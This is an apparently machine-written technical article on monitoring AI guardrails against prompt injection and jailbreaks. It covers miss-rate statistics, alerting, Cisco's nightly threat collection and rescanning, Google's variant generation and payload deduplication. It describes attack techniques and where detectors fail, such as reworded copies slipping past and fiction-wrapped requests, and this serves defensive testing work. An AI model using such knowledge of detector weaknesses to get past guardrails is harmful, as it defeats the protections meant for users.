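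All these rules depend on knowing the usual miss rate. A month of tests gives the firm 900 payloads, and if the classifier misses 45 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 6.5%. At a true rate of 6%, the five-miss rule would cause about 12 false alerts a year instead of six. At a true rate of 7%, the cumulative sum would tend to rise even if the classifier had not deteriorated, and the chart would produce an alert every few weeks.

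### What no misses can show

A night with no misses is easy to overrate. If a classifier's true miss rate is 1%, it still has about a 5% chance of catching all of 300 independent payloads. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate p at which

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05,

or about 1%. For other sample sizes, three divided by the number of payloads gives a good approximation, unless the sample is very small.

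Foundry's default scan in July 2025 was much smaller, with ten prompts in each of four categories. If none of the ten prompts in a category succeeded, the true success rate for that category could still be as high as 26%. If none of the 40 prompts succeeded, the upper limit would fall to about 7%, but only for the four categories combined. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, so a larger sample of familiar attacks wouldn't show how the system handles a new technique.

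### When the judge is unreliable

An unreliable judge can make a deterioration look smaller than it is. The judge in the earlier example reported about 7.6% when the true success rate was 3%. If the true rate doubles to 6%, the reported rate rises to 10.1%, so the doubling looks like an increase of only a third.

The judge can also change. If an update raised its error rate on failed attacks from 5% to 8%, the reported rate would rise from 7.6% to 10.5% while the true rate stayed at 3%. An engineer could not tell from the nightly figure alone whether the attacks or the judge had caused the rise.

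The team can check the judge by having it grade a fixed set of human-labeled replies every night. If the judge's error rates on these replies change, the team should investigate the judge before changing the guardrail. The team should also keep the judge's model version and instructions fixed and, when an update is unavoidable, rejudge some old replies with both versions.

Random errors remove the main advantage of a fixed set. If the judge wrongly reports 5% of failed attacks as successes, 400 failed attacks will produce about 20 false successes a night, and the list may be different each time. The pipeline could judge all the apparent successes again and keep only those marked as successes both times. If the errors were independent, only about one false success would remain, but the judge would also recognise fewer of the real successes, 81% instead of 90%. In practice, a judge that misclassifies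 a reply once may well do so again, so a person still has to check the remaining cases. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud (preview) (classic)* describes how a reviewer can record these checks by marking each result with a thumbs up or down.

The chatbot's responses also vary, so an attack may fail one night and succeed the next. A team can send each payload several times and track its success rate, as long as the number of attempts stays the same.

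### Who should get an alert, and when

Some attacks, such as those that make the mail assistant forward confidential messages or delete files, justify an immediate alert after a single miss, whatever the overall miss rate. Alerting on every miss causes few false alerts with a deterministic classifier and a fixed set. With a fresh set, it would cause too many alerts, since a classifier that misses 5% of payloads will miss at least one of 30 on 79% of nights. The firm could limit immediate alerts to severe attacks that reached their goal, and have the pipeline repeat the attack before alerting anyone. But a single failed repeat shouldn't cancel the alert, because an attack that works half the time is still dangerous.

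In its monitoring guidance, Microsoft recommends giving every alert a specific intended response and putting conditions that don't need an immediate response in a report. If a severe attack succeeds, the response might be to disable the assistant's ability to send mail, so the alert should go to an engineer who can do that at night. A slow rise in ordinary misses can wait until morning and go to the team that maintains the classifier. Isolated misses in the fresh set belong in a weekly report. Foundry supports part of this. skohlmeier gives examples of rules that open an incident in PagerDuty, a service that contacts on-call engineers, or send a message in Microsoft Teams. Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet* describes a display that groups an agent's active alerts by severity.

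An unrepaired fault can trigger the same alert every night. Promptfoo's sample script compares each result only with the 15% limit and keeps no record of earlier alerts. If a repair takes two weeks and the rate stays above the limit, the Slack channel will get 14 nearly identical messages. It would be better to open one incident and send another message only if new payloads get through, the rate rises further or the repair misses its deadline. If the team mutes an alert, the mute should expire automatically, because someone may forget to remove it.

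Too many false alerts can lead engineers to ignore real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose that a classifier deteriorates twice a year and the alerts catch it both times. Under the five-miss rule, the team gets about six false alerts a year and two real ones, so a quarter of the alerts are real. If it applies the same rule to 20 attack families, it gets about 114 false alerts a year, and fewer than 2% of all alerts are real. An engineer who has checked 50 alerts without finding a problem can reasonably expect the next one to be false. A threshold that catches more problems can therefore slow the firm's response to them.

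### When a bad rate starts to look normal

Many monitoring systems compare the latest result with a recent average. Microsoft's alerts, for example, can use dynamic thresholds, which adjust to a metric's past values. This works well for metrics with regular daily or weekly patterns, such as traffic, but it can hide a slow rise in a miss rate.

Suppose the classifier's miss rate starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point every month. After a year it is 11%, but it was never more than half a point above the previous month's average. An alert triggered by large departures from that average might never fire. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left without updates deteriorated at a similar pace.

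To prevent this, the firm can keep a dated baseline and compare every result with it. It should change the baseline only when someone has reviewed the evidence and recorded a reason, such as a new mix of attack sources. After a successful repair, it should lower the baseline, or the classifier could lose much of the improvement before an alert is triggered. The firm can also set a maximum acceptable miss rate that does not depend on past performance.

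Keeping the regression set separate helps explain a rising rate. If the classifier still catches all the old attacks but misses more fresh ones, the likely causes are new attack techniques or a change in how the pipeline collects payloads. If it also starts to miss old attacks, the team should look for a change in the classifier or the software around it. A rise limited to fresh attacks still needs a response, since real attackers can use the new techniques too.

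## Cisco: nightly collection of threats and rescanning of all stored prompts

Promptfoo and Foundry build their attacks from known strategies, so a scheduled scan is unlikely to include a technique published yesterday. Cisco, which sells a guardrail called AI Defense, looks for new techniques every night. It also keeps the prompts it gathers in one database and tests each new version of the guardrail on them. Swanda and colleagues modelled the system on how antivirus companies work. They argue that no known guardrail can stop every new attack, so a vendor should focus on responding quickly rather than on building the best detector for one point in time.

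### From a new paper to a rule

Suppose a paper on arXiv, a website for research that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes a jailbreak that places a harmful request inside a fixed fictional story. That night, Cisco's software downloads the past 24 hours of papers on AI, security and language, along with new material from security blogs, vulnerability databases and companies that sell threat information. Analysts can add reports by hand, and Cisco's researchers contribute their findings. The software removes duplicates, then extracts and summarises the text.

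The system automatically scores each report, puts those above a threshold in a queue for analysts and archives the rest. When an analyst opens a paper from the queue, a language model drafts an analysis covering how the attack works, which models it affects, how often it reportedly succeeds and whether a text-matching rule could catch it. The analyst checks the draft against the paper, compares the attack with those Cisco already covers and considers which legitimate prompts a rule might block.

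She then writes the rule in YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to identify malicious files by their contents. A YARA rule can combine phrases, character patterns and logical conditions. Such a rule suits an attack with a fixed story, but an attacker who rewrites the story may get past it. So the team also adds the technique to a program that applies it to a list of harmful requests. The resulting prompts give the developers training data before they have seen many real examples. The program records the technique behind each prompt, so a developer can keep every example of one technique out of training and use those examples as a test.

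Cisco has published one timeline, for the "Sandwich Attack", which mixes several languages. The attack appeared on arXiv on 9 April. By 12 April Cisco had added examples to its testing product and detection logic to its guardrail, and on 26 April its testers used the attack successfully on a customer's models. Three days is fast, but this is a single example that Cisco chose, and it doesn't show how many attacks the new logic caught.

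### Which reports reach an analyst

Cisco scores each report with the formula

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3.

T is the average priority of the attack techniques in the report, and M is the average priority of the affected models or applications. S is the credibility of the source. E is the ease of implementation, which combines how easily an attacker could use the technique, whether a rule could detect it, and whether data or code for it exist. The weights add up to three, so P is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 5. Cisco sets the priorities behind T and M in advance and reviews them regularly. For example, indirect prompt injection has a high priority because attackers use it often and it can do serious damage. The written definition of T also mentions models, which would count them twice, but in the explanation of the weights T covers only techniques.

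In an invented example, a paper has T = 4, M = 3, S = 2 and E = 5. Its score is (4 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5) / 3, or 3.3. If a source with S = 4 reported the same attack, the score would be 4.0. With a threshold of 3.5, an analyst would see the second report, but the system would archive the first.

Swanda and colleagues give arXiv a lower credibility score because its papers are not peer-reviewed and are sometimes theoretical. This saves analysts from chasing attacks that don't work. But source credibility makes up a third of the score, as much as the technique itself, so a report with S = 2 can score at most 4.0, even if everything else gets a 5. The Sandwich Attack also came from arXiv, and it worked on a customer's models 17 days later.

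A low score can delay a report even if it reaches the queue. Suppose the threshold is 3 and analysts can read ten reports a day. If nine new reports a day score above 3.5 and four score between 3 and 3.5, analysts who always take the highest score will read only one of those four. After a week, 21 reports will be waiting, and the paper with 3.3 could be among them for as long as reports keep arriving at this rate.

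The formula also puts unfamiliar techniques at a disadvantage. A technique that isn't on Cisco's priority list gets the lowest possible score for T. If that is 0, the paper in the example drops from 3.3 to 2.0, even though an unlisted technique may be the kind that the guardrail misses. Cisco can add temporary priorities for 30, 60 or 90 days, but someone has to notice the technique first. E has a similar but smaller effect, because an attack that no rule can detect scores lower than one that a rule can detect.

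Credibility depends mostly on whether the attack works, which a test can show. If a paper comes with examples, a pipeline could replay them overnight, before anyone scores the report, and move any that succeed against both the guardrail and a model to the front of the queue. Analysts could also read a random sample of the archive. If they read 20 of a week's 300 archived reports and found two working attacks, the best estimate would be 30 among the 300. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 95, but even 4 would be a reason to reconsider the threshold.

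### What each source misses

Papers often explain an attack in full and provide code, but researchers have little reason to publish a crude trick that still works. Forums are a better source for such tricks, though they also contain many duplicates and, as Piet and colleagues found, many prompts that aren't valid attacks. Incident reports cover attacks that did real damage, but they tend to arrive late and leave out the payload, and they don't cover attacks that went unnoticed.

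Customer traffic contains the attacks that people are using. Cisco stores the guardrail's response and, if the customer allows it, the prompt. Missed attacks are hard to find because the guardrail has marked them as ordinary messages. Cisco's system favours detections and borderline scores when it selects prompts for human review, so an attack that the guardrail confidently scored as harmless may never reach a person unless a rule, a labelling model or another company's guardrail flags it. Sangfor relies more directly on such misses. Every retraining round in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* began with a threat that the production guardrail had let through on live traffic.

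Other languages are a gap in all of these sources. Of Sangfor's 15 threat scenarios, the only one that its automated process could not fix was an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little training text. Cisco translates stored prompts, which can show whether a known attack gets through in Russian but is less useful for finding attacks that depend on a language's own slang or spelling. Published tests don't fill the gap either. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) notes that the reports on several leading guardrail models give no separate results for Russian prompt injection, even for models that support Russian. Harmless inputs need the same attention, because filters designed for English may react to ordinary words in other languages. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) gives the example of "hoe", the Dutch word for "how".

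Older research on threat information suggests that sources rarely make each other redundant. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses over nearly eight months in 2017 and 2018. Among addresses that scanned other computers, 73% appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for password-guessing attacks and over 97% in the other four categories. Commercial sources also overlapped little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors on 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track, and found an average overlap of 2.5% to 4.0%. Shared items reached the slower vendor about a month late on average. Attack techniques are broader than single addresses, so sources of jailbreaks probably overlap more.

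### Counting by source

A team can check its coverage by counting what each source contributes. The following example uses invented counts for one month, which exclude near-duplicates and invalid payloads.

| Source | Payloads | Attack families | Families found only here | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 300 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Security blogs | 120 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Forums | 60 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
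| Customer traffic | 15 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Incident reports | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All sources | 500 | 20 | 11 | 38 |

Li and colleagues define a feed's exclusive contribution as the share of its items that appear in no other feed. For prompts, this is better calculated by attack family, because two payloads that use the same trick usually have different wording and would both count as unique. Papers supply 60% of the payloads, but only three of their 12 families are exclusive to them. Forums supply 12%, and four of their eight families are exclusive.

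Now suppose the forum changes its login page and the collector stops receiving posts. The miss rate falls from 38 / 500 (7.6%) to 23 / 440 (5.2%), even though the guardrail hasn't changed. An alert for high miss rates will not fire, and the drop in payloads could easily be mistaken for a month with fewer new threats.

The pipeline therefore needs an alert for when a source stops supplying new data. The forum normally provides two payloads a day. If they arrived independently, the probability of a day without any would be about 14%, but the probability of three such days in a row would be only 0.25%. Forum posts come in bursts, so a real pipeline should wait somewhat longer before alerting. Incident reports arrive five times a month, so even two weeks without one would be weak evidence of a fault. It is better to record whether each download succeeded, separately from how many new payloads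 it contained. While a source is down, the chart should show its last known miss rate with the date, or mark it as missing, instead of averaging the remaining sources.

Repeated entries in a feed can have the same effect as missing ones. Li and colleagues found gaps in public feeds, but they also found one feed that reposted all its earlier data at the end of every month, so that over 64% of its entries appeared seven times. If a source in the invented month reposted 400 old payloads that the guardrail already catches, the miss rate would fall from 7.6% to 4.2%. To prevent this, the pipeline has to check new entries against everything it has stored, because checking only the last 24 hours would let the old payloads back in.

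The overlap between sources also gives a rough estimate of how many families are missing from all of them. The table lists 12 families from papers and eight from forums, with four appearing in both. If the two sources were independent, the total would be about 12 × 8 / 4 = 24, four more than the team has seen. Forum users who copy attacks from papers increase the overlap, which makes this estimate too low.

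A fixed list of techniques makes other gaps visible, because a technique with no payloads leaves an empty row. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) provides such a list, with 19 attacker objectives and more than 150 techniques and subtechniques, according to *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026). But when a team adds tests to fill the gaps, it can no longer compare the new miss rate with the old one. Cisco's *AI Defense Updates* reports that its product for testing customers' models had grown to over 50 techniques and over 100 harmful goals, increases of 30% and 100%. If the product combined every technique with every goal, it would have 2.6 times as many tests as before. To compare results from before and after that update, a customer would need to separate the old tests from the new ones.

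### One row for every prompt

Cisco's database has what Swanda and colleagues call a knowledge table, with a row for each prompt. Each row contains the prompt's origin, language, labels, rule matches and scores from different guardrails. A background process fills in missing entries. When the developers finish a new version of the guardrail, the stored prompts have no scores from it yet, so the process runs the new version on them in order of priority.

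This turns years of collected prompts into one large regression set. In an invented example with a decision threshold of 0.80, four rows might look like this:

| Prompt | Label | Current guardrail | Upcoming guardrail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak from a paper | Attack | 0.62, lets through | 0.91, blocks | Repaired miss |
| Jailbreak from a forum | Attack | 0.88, blocks | 0.74, lets through | New miss |
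| Customer's question about locks | Harmless | 0.20, lets through | 0.83, blocks | New false positive |
| Customer's role-play | Labellers disagree | 0.55, lets through | 0.57, lets through | Needs human review |

If the developers compared only the number of attacks caught, the two versions would look equal. The rows show that the new version catches one attack the old one missed, misses one the old one caught, and would annoy a customer.

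Rescanning can also find past attacks that went unnoticed. If an analyst writes a rule today for an attack described in a paper published yesterday, the system runs it against all stored prompts and may find that a customer received the same attack two months ago. The firm can then warn the customer and add a real example to its tests.

The rescans don't include prompts from customers who don't share them. When only the rules change, the system reuses stored model scores to save time. This is reasonable because Cisco never alters a released version, but such a rescan can't detect a fault in the running model. A rescan inside the database also bypasses the customer's application, so it wouldn't have found the broken link that Liao reproduced.

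### Where the labels come from

Cisco combines labels from several language models, human reviewers, rule matches and the datasets that prompts came from. Swanda and colleagues argue that if a single tool supplied all the labels, the guardrail could never become better than that tool.

Combining sources helps most when they are independent, and rule matches are not independent of a guardrail that uses the same rules. Suppose a guardrail catches 60 of 100 real attacks through its rules, and each match counts as proof of an attack. If the other labellers recognise only half of the 40 missed attacks, the table will contain 80 labelled attacks and 20 misses, so the miss rate will appear to be 25% when it is actually 40%. A human check of random unflagged prompts can reveal this error, but it requires many prompts if attacks are rare.

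Simple automatic labels can also fail in the other direction, by marking attacks as harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes a rule that labeled the output of an agent's tools as an attack only if it contained the planted text word for word. The test software had changed the line breaks and special characters, so the rule labeled every output that contained one of the attacks as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged these outputs would have appeared to produce false positives. The researchers solved the problem by running the same tool call with and without the attack and comparing the outputs.

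Labellers also need to agree on what they are looking for. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes Cisco's newer approach, which replaces short definitions with long rule documents. The one for harassment has over 300 lines. Berlin and Swanda gave the same documents to three human annotators and three language models and had them label 392 conversations from a public test set. For non-violent crime, the humans were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations and the models on 8.4%. For harassment, the figures were 4.3% and 3.8%.

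The long documents reduced disagreement between the stronger models to fewer than three per 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. That approaches the accuracy a guardrail needs to meet a 0.1% false positive target, but models can agree and still be wrong. The experiments covered only harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, so they provide no evidence about labels for prompt injection.

The new labels record the user's intent separately from the harmful content of a conversation. If an attacker asks for something harmful and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. A pipeline could use this distinction to tell an attack that got past the guardrail from one that reached its goal. It should also store the version of the definition with each label. Berlin and Swanda report that small differences in definition can change the share of flagged conversations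 tenfold, so revising the definition could change the miss rate more than revising the guardrail would.

### Fast rules and slow models

Cisco releases rules faster than models because it can better predict what a rule will do. Before a release, the system runs the new rule on all stored prompts and lists every verdict that would change. Staff inspect the list, then rescan a large set of prompts with the complete guardrail in a test environment and release the rule to customers gradually. If a rule matches none of a million harmless prompts, its actual false positive rate is probably below three in a million. For a firm with 50,000 harmless messages a day, that would mean at most about one wrongly blocked message a week, if its messages resemble the stored ones. New messages may differ from stored ones, as Microsoft's faulty phishing rule showed.

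A retrained model is less predictable, so its release takes days to weeks. The developers run it beside the current version in a test environment, and the threat analysts and model owners review the differences. They may add rules to correct systematic errors. The new version then goes into a shadow deployment, much like Uber's, before Cisco moves customers to it in stages. The release decision depends on changes in the false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of all inputs flagged.

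Shadow results can mislead if the team looks only at totals. Suppose that out of 100,000 messages, both versions flag the same 900, the current version alone flags another 100, and the new version alone flags another 400. The totals are 1,000 and 1,300, but the increase could come from better detection or from false positives. Reviewers can find out which by reading the 500 messages on which the versions disagree. This won't reveal attacks that both versions miss, so the team still needs the stored attacks.

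A quick rule can stop many attacks while a model is being retrained. In a rough calculation, attackers use a new technique 40 times a day, a retrained model arrives after 21 days and catches 95% of attempts, and a rule arrives after three days and catches 70%. Over 30 days, 858 attacks get through without the rule and 354 with it. The rule helps less if attackers adapt to it. If they change their wording after the first week and the rule then catches only 10%, 690 attacks get through.

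Rules can also hide a model's weaknesses, because the complete guardrail passes a test when a rule catches an attack that the model would have missed. Cisco stores model scores and rule matches separately, so its developers can list the attacks that only a rule stops and check whether the next model catches them before removing the rule.

Cisco keeps the old version running when it releases a new one, so it can quickly reverse a bad update. Customers may therefore have different protection on the same day, and a single miss rate for the guardrail can be wrong for some of them. Other vendors update everyone at once. In *Model updates*, Lapine (2026) announced in March that CrowdStrike's detector for malicious prompts now used several models together and that the change would apply automatically. A customer of such a service should expect verdicts to change overnight and would need its own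 regression set to see which ones changed.

### Evidence that it works

Swanda and colleagues describe the architecture but report no miss rates, and they don't compare the guardrail with one without nightly updates. They write that use in production has confirmed the platform's effectiveness, but they give no figures. Chang presented the same pipeline in February 2026, also without performance results.

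The most useful later figures come from Sendín, an engineer at the consultancy ML6, who tested four commercial guardrails at default or nearly default settings on about 80,000 Dutch prompts. About 63% of the prompts were harmless.

| Guardrail | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| Microsoft | 36.2% | 10.9% |
| Cisco | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Google | 15.4% | 15.5% |

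Cisco had the best balance, missing almost as few attacks as Google with far fewer false positives. Sendín's biography mentions previous work with Cisco, so the test is not entirely independent. Cisco's false positive rate of 8.9% would also be far too high for the invented firm, where it would flag 4,450 harmless messages every day. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because the test included deliberately ambiguous prompts.

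Cisco then reported its own results for nine languages, with 5,800 to 5,900 conversations in each. The false positive rate ranged from 2.3% to 5.8%. Cisco generated the correct answers from its own definitions, so the test measures how well the guardrail follows those definitions more than how well it stops attacks. The company also suggests that the false positive rate would be much lower in real use because attacks made up about 14% of the test and are rarer in practice. But having fewer attacks wouldn't change the false positive rate. It would fall only if customers' harmless messages were easier to classify than those in the test.

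Cisco also publishes a ranking of how well AI models resist attacks, but it tests the models without guardrails, so the ranking does not measure this platform's performance.

None of these tests isolates the effect of nightly collection. Cisco could measure it, since it keeps old versions of its guardrail unchanged. It could test the January and June versions on attacks that first appeared in July, and the difference in miss rate would show the effect of five months of updates. To separate the effect of the nightly reports from that of ordinary retraining, Cisco would also need a version retrained on the same schedule but without the reports or the rules that came from them.

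## Google Workspace: cataloguing attacks, removing duplicates and generating variants

Cisco could measure what its nightly updates contribute by testing a guardrail with and without them. Google runs tests of this kind on Workspace, its set of office applications, where the AI assistant Gemini can read a user's emails and files. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the process. It covers only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI system reads, as in the invoice attack.

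### From a finding to a set of variants

Google's catalogue of attacks has four sources. Its own testers attack the products while playing realistic users, and automated programs generate payloads and revise them. Outside researchers report attacks through a reward programme, and Google invites some of them to live events where they can attack features before release. Staff also look for publicly disclosed attacks in blogs, social media and the press. Attacks from the first three sources are aimed at Google's own products, so they are more likely to work there than an attack from a paper.

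Staff reproduce each new finding, check whether the catalogue already contains it, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. If an attack is urgent, Google can change a setting or, like Cisco, add a text-matching rule before retraining a model.

Google then uses Simula, a framework for generating synthetic data, to expand each attack into variants. It uses these variants to train and validate the defences, and to update the dataset with which it measures how well they work. According to Gavish, the new workflow has "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%". This figure measures data production, not how many attacks the defences catch, and the post gives no miss rates or attack success rates. For example, a team that goes from 1,000 to 1,750 variants of the same 50 attacks generates 75% more data but still tests only 50 attacks.

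### How Simula generates data

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) explains how Simula works. A language model lists the ways in which examples can differ and expands each one into a tree of categories. For the invoice attack, the trees might cover the type of file, the position of the hidden instruction, the action the attacker wants and the language. Simula picks a category from each tree. The model turns the combination into a short brief, then writes an example from it. Simula can also have the model make some of the briefs more complex. The model then checks each example against its brief, and Simula revises or discards those that fail.

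Five file types, four positions, five actions and two languages would give 200 combinations. With 100 variants, at most half of them could be covered, while 800 would allow four for each. But if the model writes many briefs for the same combination separately, they become increasingly similar. Simula therefore has the model write several at once and uses only some of them. For very large datasets, it shows the model its earlier attempts instead.

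The variants can only cover what is in the trees, so if the model leaves out calendar invitations, generating more variants won't add them. Davidson and colleagues found that Simula's trees covered about three quarters of the categories in classifications made by experts. Trees that the model wrote without Simula's repeated proposals and corrections covered about half.

The checking step could also make a test too easy. In an experiment with maths problems, the model was more likely to reject answers to problems it rated as more complex, even among problems that humans had rated as equally difficult. If the same happened with attacks, Simula would discard some of the hardest variants. Checking the text also can't show whether an attack still works, so each variant needs to be tested against the assistant with the detector switched off. Davidson and colleagues evaluated Simula on questions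 about cybersecurity, law, maths and other school subjects, so their results provide little evidence of how well it generates prompt injections.

### What a test with and without a defence isolates

To measure a defence's effect, Google uses a standard set of test material to simulate attacks on many features of Workspace applications such as Gmail and Docs. It runs the complete test once with the defence and once without it. If nothing else changes, the difference in attack success rate shows how much protection the defence adds to the others.

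Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several other defences for Gemini. Classifiers remove emails and files that contain malicious instructions before Gemini uses them. Google also reminds Gemini in the prompt to ignore such instructions, removes suspicious links, and asks users to confirm risky actions. These defences can overlap, as in the following invented results for 1,000 attacks.

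| Classifier | Link filter | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 200 |
| On | Off | 50 |
| Off | On | 60 |
| On | On | 40 |

The classifier prevents 20 successful attacks when the link filter is on and 150 when it is off. The first number is the protection the product would lose today if the classifier failed, and the second is the protection the classifier would provide if the link filter failed. A team that removed only one defence at a time would see 20 more successful attacks without the classifier or 10 more without the link filter, and might conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both would let through 160 more.

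As with Promptfoo's scans, the team also has to record the classifier's verdict on every attack if it wants to know the miss rate.

Chance can also affect the comparison, because Gemini may respond differently to the same attack from one run to the next. If two runs with identical settings can differ by 15 successes, a difference of 20 is weak evidence that the defence helps. The team can repeat both runs and compare the results attack by attack. It also needs to run ordinary emails through both versions to measure false positives. Because the test attacks are fixed in advance, the result may not hold for an attacker who adapts to the defence, a problem that Google DeepMind has studied separately.

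### When one template fills the test set

Generating variants can fill a test set with near-duplicates. Suppose a set contains 1,000 payloads, of which 600 come from one template and 400 are distinct, and the detector misses 80 of the 400. The overall miss rate then depends mostly on whether the detector recognises the template. It is 8% if the detector catches all 600 and 68% if it misses them all.

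| | All payloads counted | Template counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Detector catches the template | 80 / 1,000 = 8% | 80 / 401 = 20.0% |
| Detector misses the template | 680 / 1,000 = 68% | 81 / 401 = 20.2% |

Counting the template once gives about 20% either way, which is a better estimate of how the detector handles different attacks. The raw count also overstates the precision of the result. If all 1,000 payloads were independent, a rate of 8% would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. With 401 independent payloads and a rate of 20%, the margin is about 3.9 points.

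The raw count is still useful if the payloads are a fair sample of real traffic. If 60% of the attacks on customers use this template and the detector misses it, 68% of attacks do get through. But if the team's own generator produced the 600 copies, their number depends only on how long the generator ran.

### Finding the duplicates

Google's post doesn't say how its staff recognise duplicates. Other researchers have used several methods, each of which makes different mistakes.

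The simplest method is to compare exact hashes, short codes calculated from a text. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues converted web pages to a standard form before hashing them, so pages that differed only in formatting or capital letters got the same code. Any other difference normally produces a different code, as Broder (2000) points out in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*. Forty invoices with different supplier names would therefore count as forty attacks. Recent guardrail research still uses such simple checks. For example, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) removes only empty and duplicate strings from one of its prompt-injection datasets.

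Standardising the text can also make different attacks look like duplicates. If an attacker uses formatting to hide an instruction, removing the formatting makes the payload identical to one with the same instruction in plain view. The pipeline should therefore standardise a copy for comparison and replay the original.

MinHash finds texts that share much of their wording. Broder and colleagues split each text into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles. The resemblance of texts A and B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two texts together:

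r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|.

Comparing every pair of pages in the collection of 30 million would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons. MinHash avoids this by putting all possible shingles in a random order and recording which of a text's shingles comes first. Every shingle in the two texts is equally likely to come first, and the texts have the same first shingle only if both contain it. The probability of a match therefore equals the resemblance. Repeating this with, say, 100 random orders gives a good estimate of the resemblance from a short record of each text.

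Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used MinHash on large text collections and then checked how many edits separated the candidate pairs. In one collection of web pages they found a group of 250,933 near-duplicates. Many near-duplicates differed only in details such as place names, products or dates, much like the invoices. With their settings, a pair with resemblance s becomes a candidate with probability

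1 − (1 − s^20)^450.

The method has a 99.5% chance of finding a copy with a resemblance of 0.8 but only a 30% chance at 0.7, so it misses many looser copies.

MinHash works poorly on short prompts. With five-word shingles, changing one word in the middle of a 60-word prompt reduces the resemblance to 84%, but the same change in a 12-word prompt reduces it to 23%. Long documents cause a different problem for indirect prompt injection. Two copies of a 500-word email have a resemblance of about 91% even if they contain completely different 20-word instructions, while two unrelated emails of that length with the same instruction have a resemblance of less than 2%. MinHash would thus group payloads by the surrounding email rather than by the attack. The team can avoid this by comparing only the instructions, or by measuring containment, the share of one text's shingles that also appear in the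 other. The shared instruction would have a containment of 100% in both unrelated emails.

Linking similar texts into groups can also join attacks that have little in common. Broder and colleagues note that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 1 and version 100 are very different. If a program produces an attack through 100 small edits, linking each version to the next puts the first and last in the same group.

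Embeddings can find duplicates that are worded differently. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) sorts these lists into clusters, compares every pair within each cluster and keeps one example from each group of near-duplicates. This method could recognise a reworded instruction to forward the mailbox as a duplicate.

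However, a loose threshold merges texts that only share a subject. Abbas and colleagues found that, in one cluster, a loose threshold removed many different advertisements for Nike shoes. Similarly, a direct instruction to forward a mailbox and the same instruction placed inside a fictional story could count as duplicates, even though a detector might catch only one of them. Abbas and colleagues chose their threshold by hand to reach a desired dataset size. That makes sense for reducing training costs, but a security team that did the same would be deciding in advance how many different attacks it had. *CuraWeb* (2026) argues that a fixed threshold such as 0.95 removes too many useful documents near the threshold, and replaces it with a weighted vote.

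Grouping by technique can connect attacks that share neither wording nor subject. *DecipherGuard* (2025) created its test set by applying ten jailbreak techniques to existing harmful requests, so each payload has a known technique and a known original request. For attacks that someone else wrote, a person or a model has to identify the technique, and the result depends on the categories used. *SoK* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into five broad categories, one of which is "manual". If a team counted each category once, adding a new handwritten technique might not increase the number of groups.

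A simpler grouping method works when the templates are known. Piet and colleagues linked jailbreaks to 76 known prompts by comparing the first 150 characters. This is quick, but a new opening sentence would hide the connection.

A pipeline can apply these methods in order of effort, starting with exact hashes and ending with human classification. Someone should also read a random sample of the merged pairs, because an attack that a filter wrongly removes will not appear in any later results.

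### When a small edit changes the verdict

Near-duplicate attacks may look the same to a person but get different verdicts from a detector, and they can also differ in whether they work. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) generated many altered copies of harmful prompts and collected 1,000 that had succeeded against an older open model and 1,000 that had failed.

Suppose the detector catches 570 of the 600 copies in the earlier example. If the pipeline keeps one copy at random, there is a 95% chance that it will keep one the detector catches. The team would then probably consider the template solved. But an attacker who sent 20 randomly chosen copies would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

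Harmless near-duplicates of attacks are useful too, because comparing the two shows whether a detector reacts to the attack or to the text around it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested Meta's injection detector, Prompt Guard, using similar texts without the injections as harmless inputs. At the chosen threshold, Prompt Guard detected 71.4% of the injections with a false positive rate of 1%. A duplicate filter that ignored labels might delete either the attack or its harmless counterpart, so the filter should compare only inputs with the same label.

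### Deleting copies or giving them less weight

The alternative to deleting near-duplicates is to replay all of them and give each group the same weight. With G groups, the weighted miss rate is

(1 / G) × the sum over all groups of (misses in the group / payloads in the group).

In the example, the template is one group with a miss rate of 30 / 600, or 5%, and each of the other 400 payloads is its own group. The weighted rate is (80 + 0.05) / 401, or 20.0%. The 600 copies no longer dominate the result, but the engineer still gets the 30 that the detector missed and can look for what they have in common. *SoftDedup* (2024) applies a similar idea to training data by reweighting the data instead of deleting duplicates.

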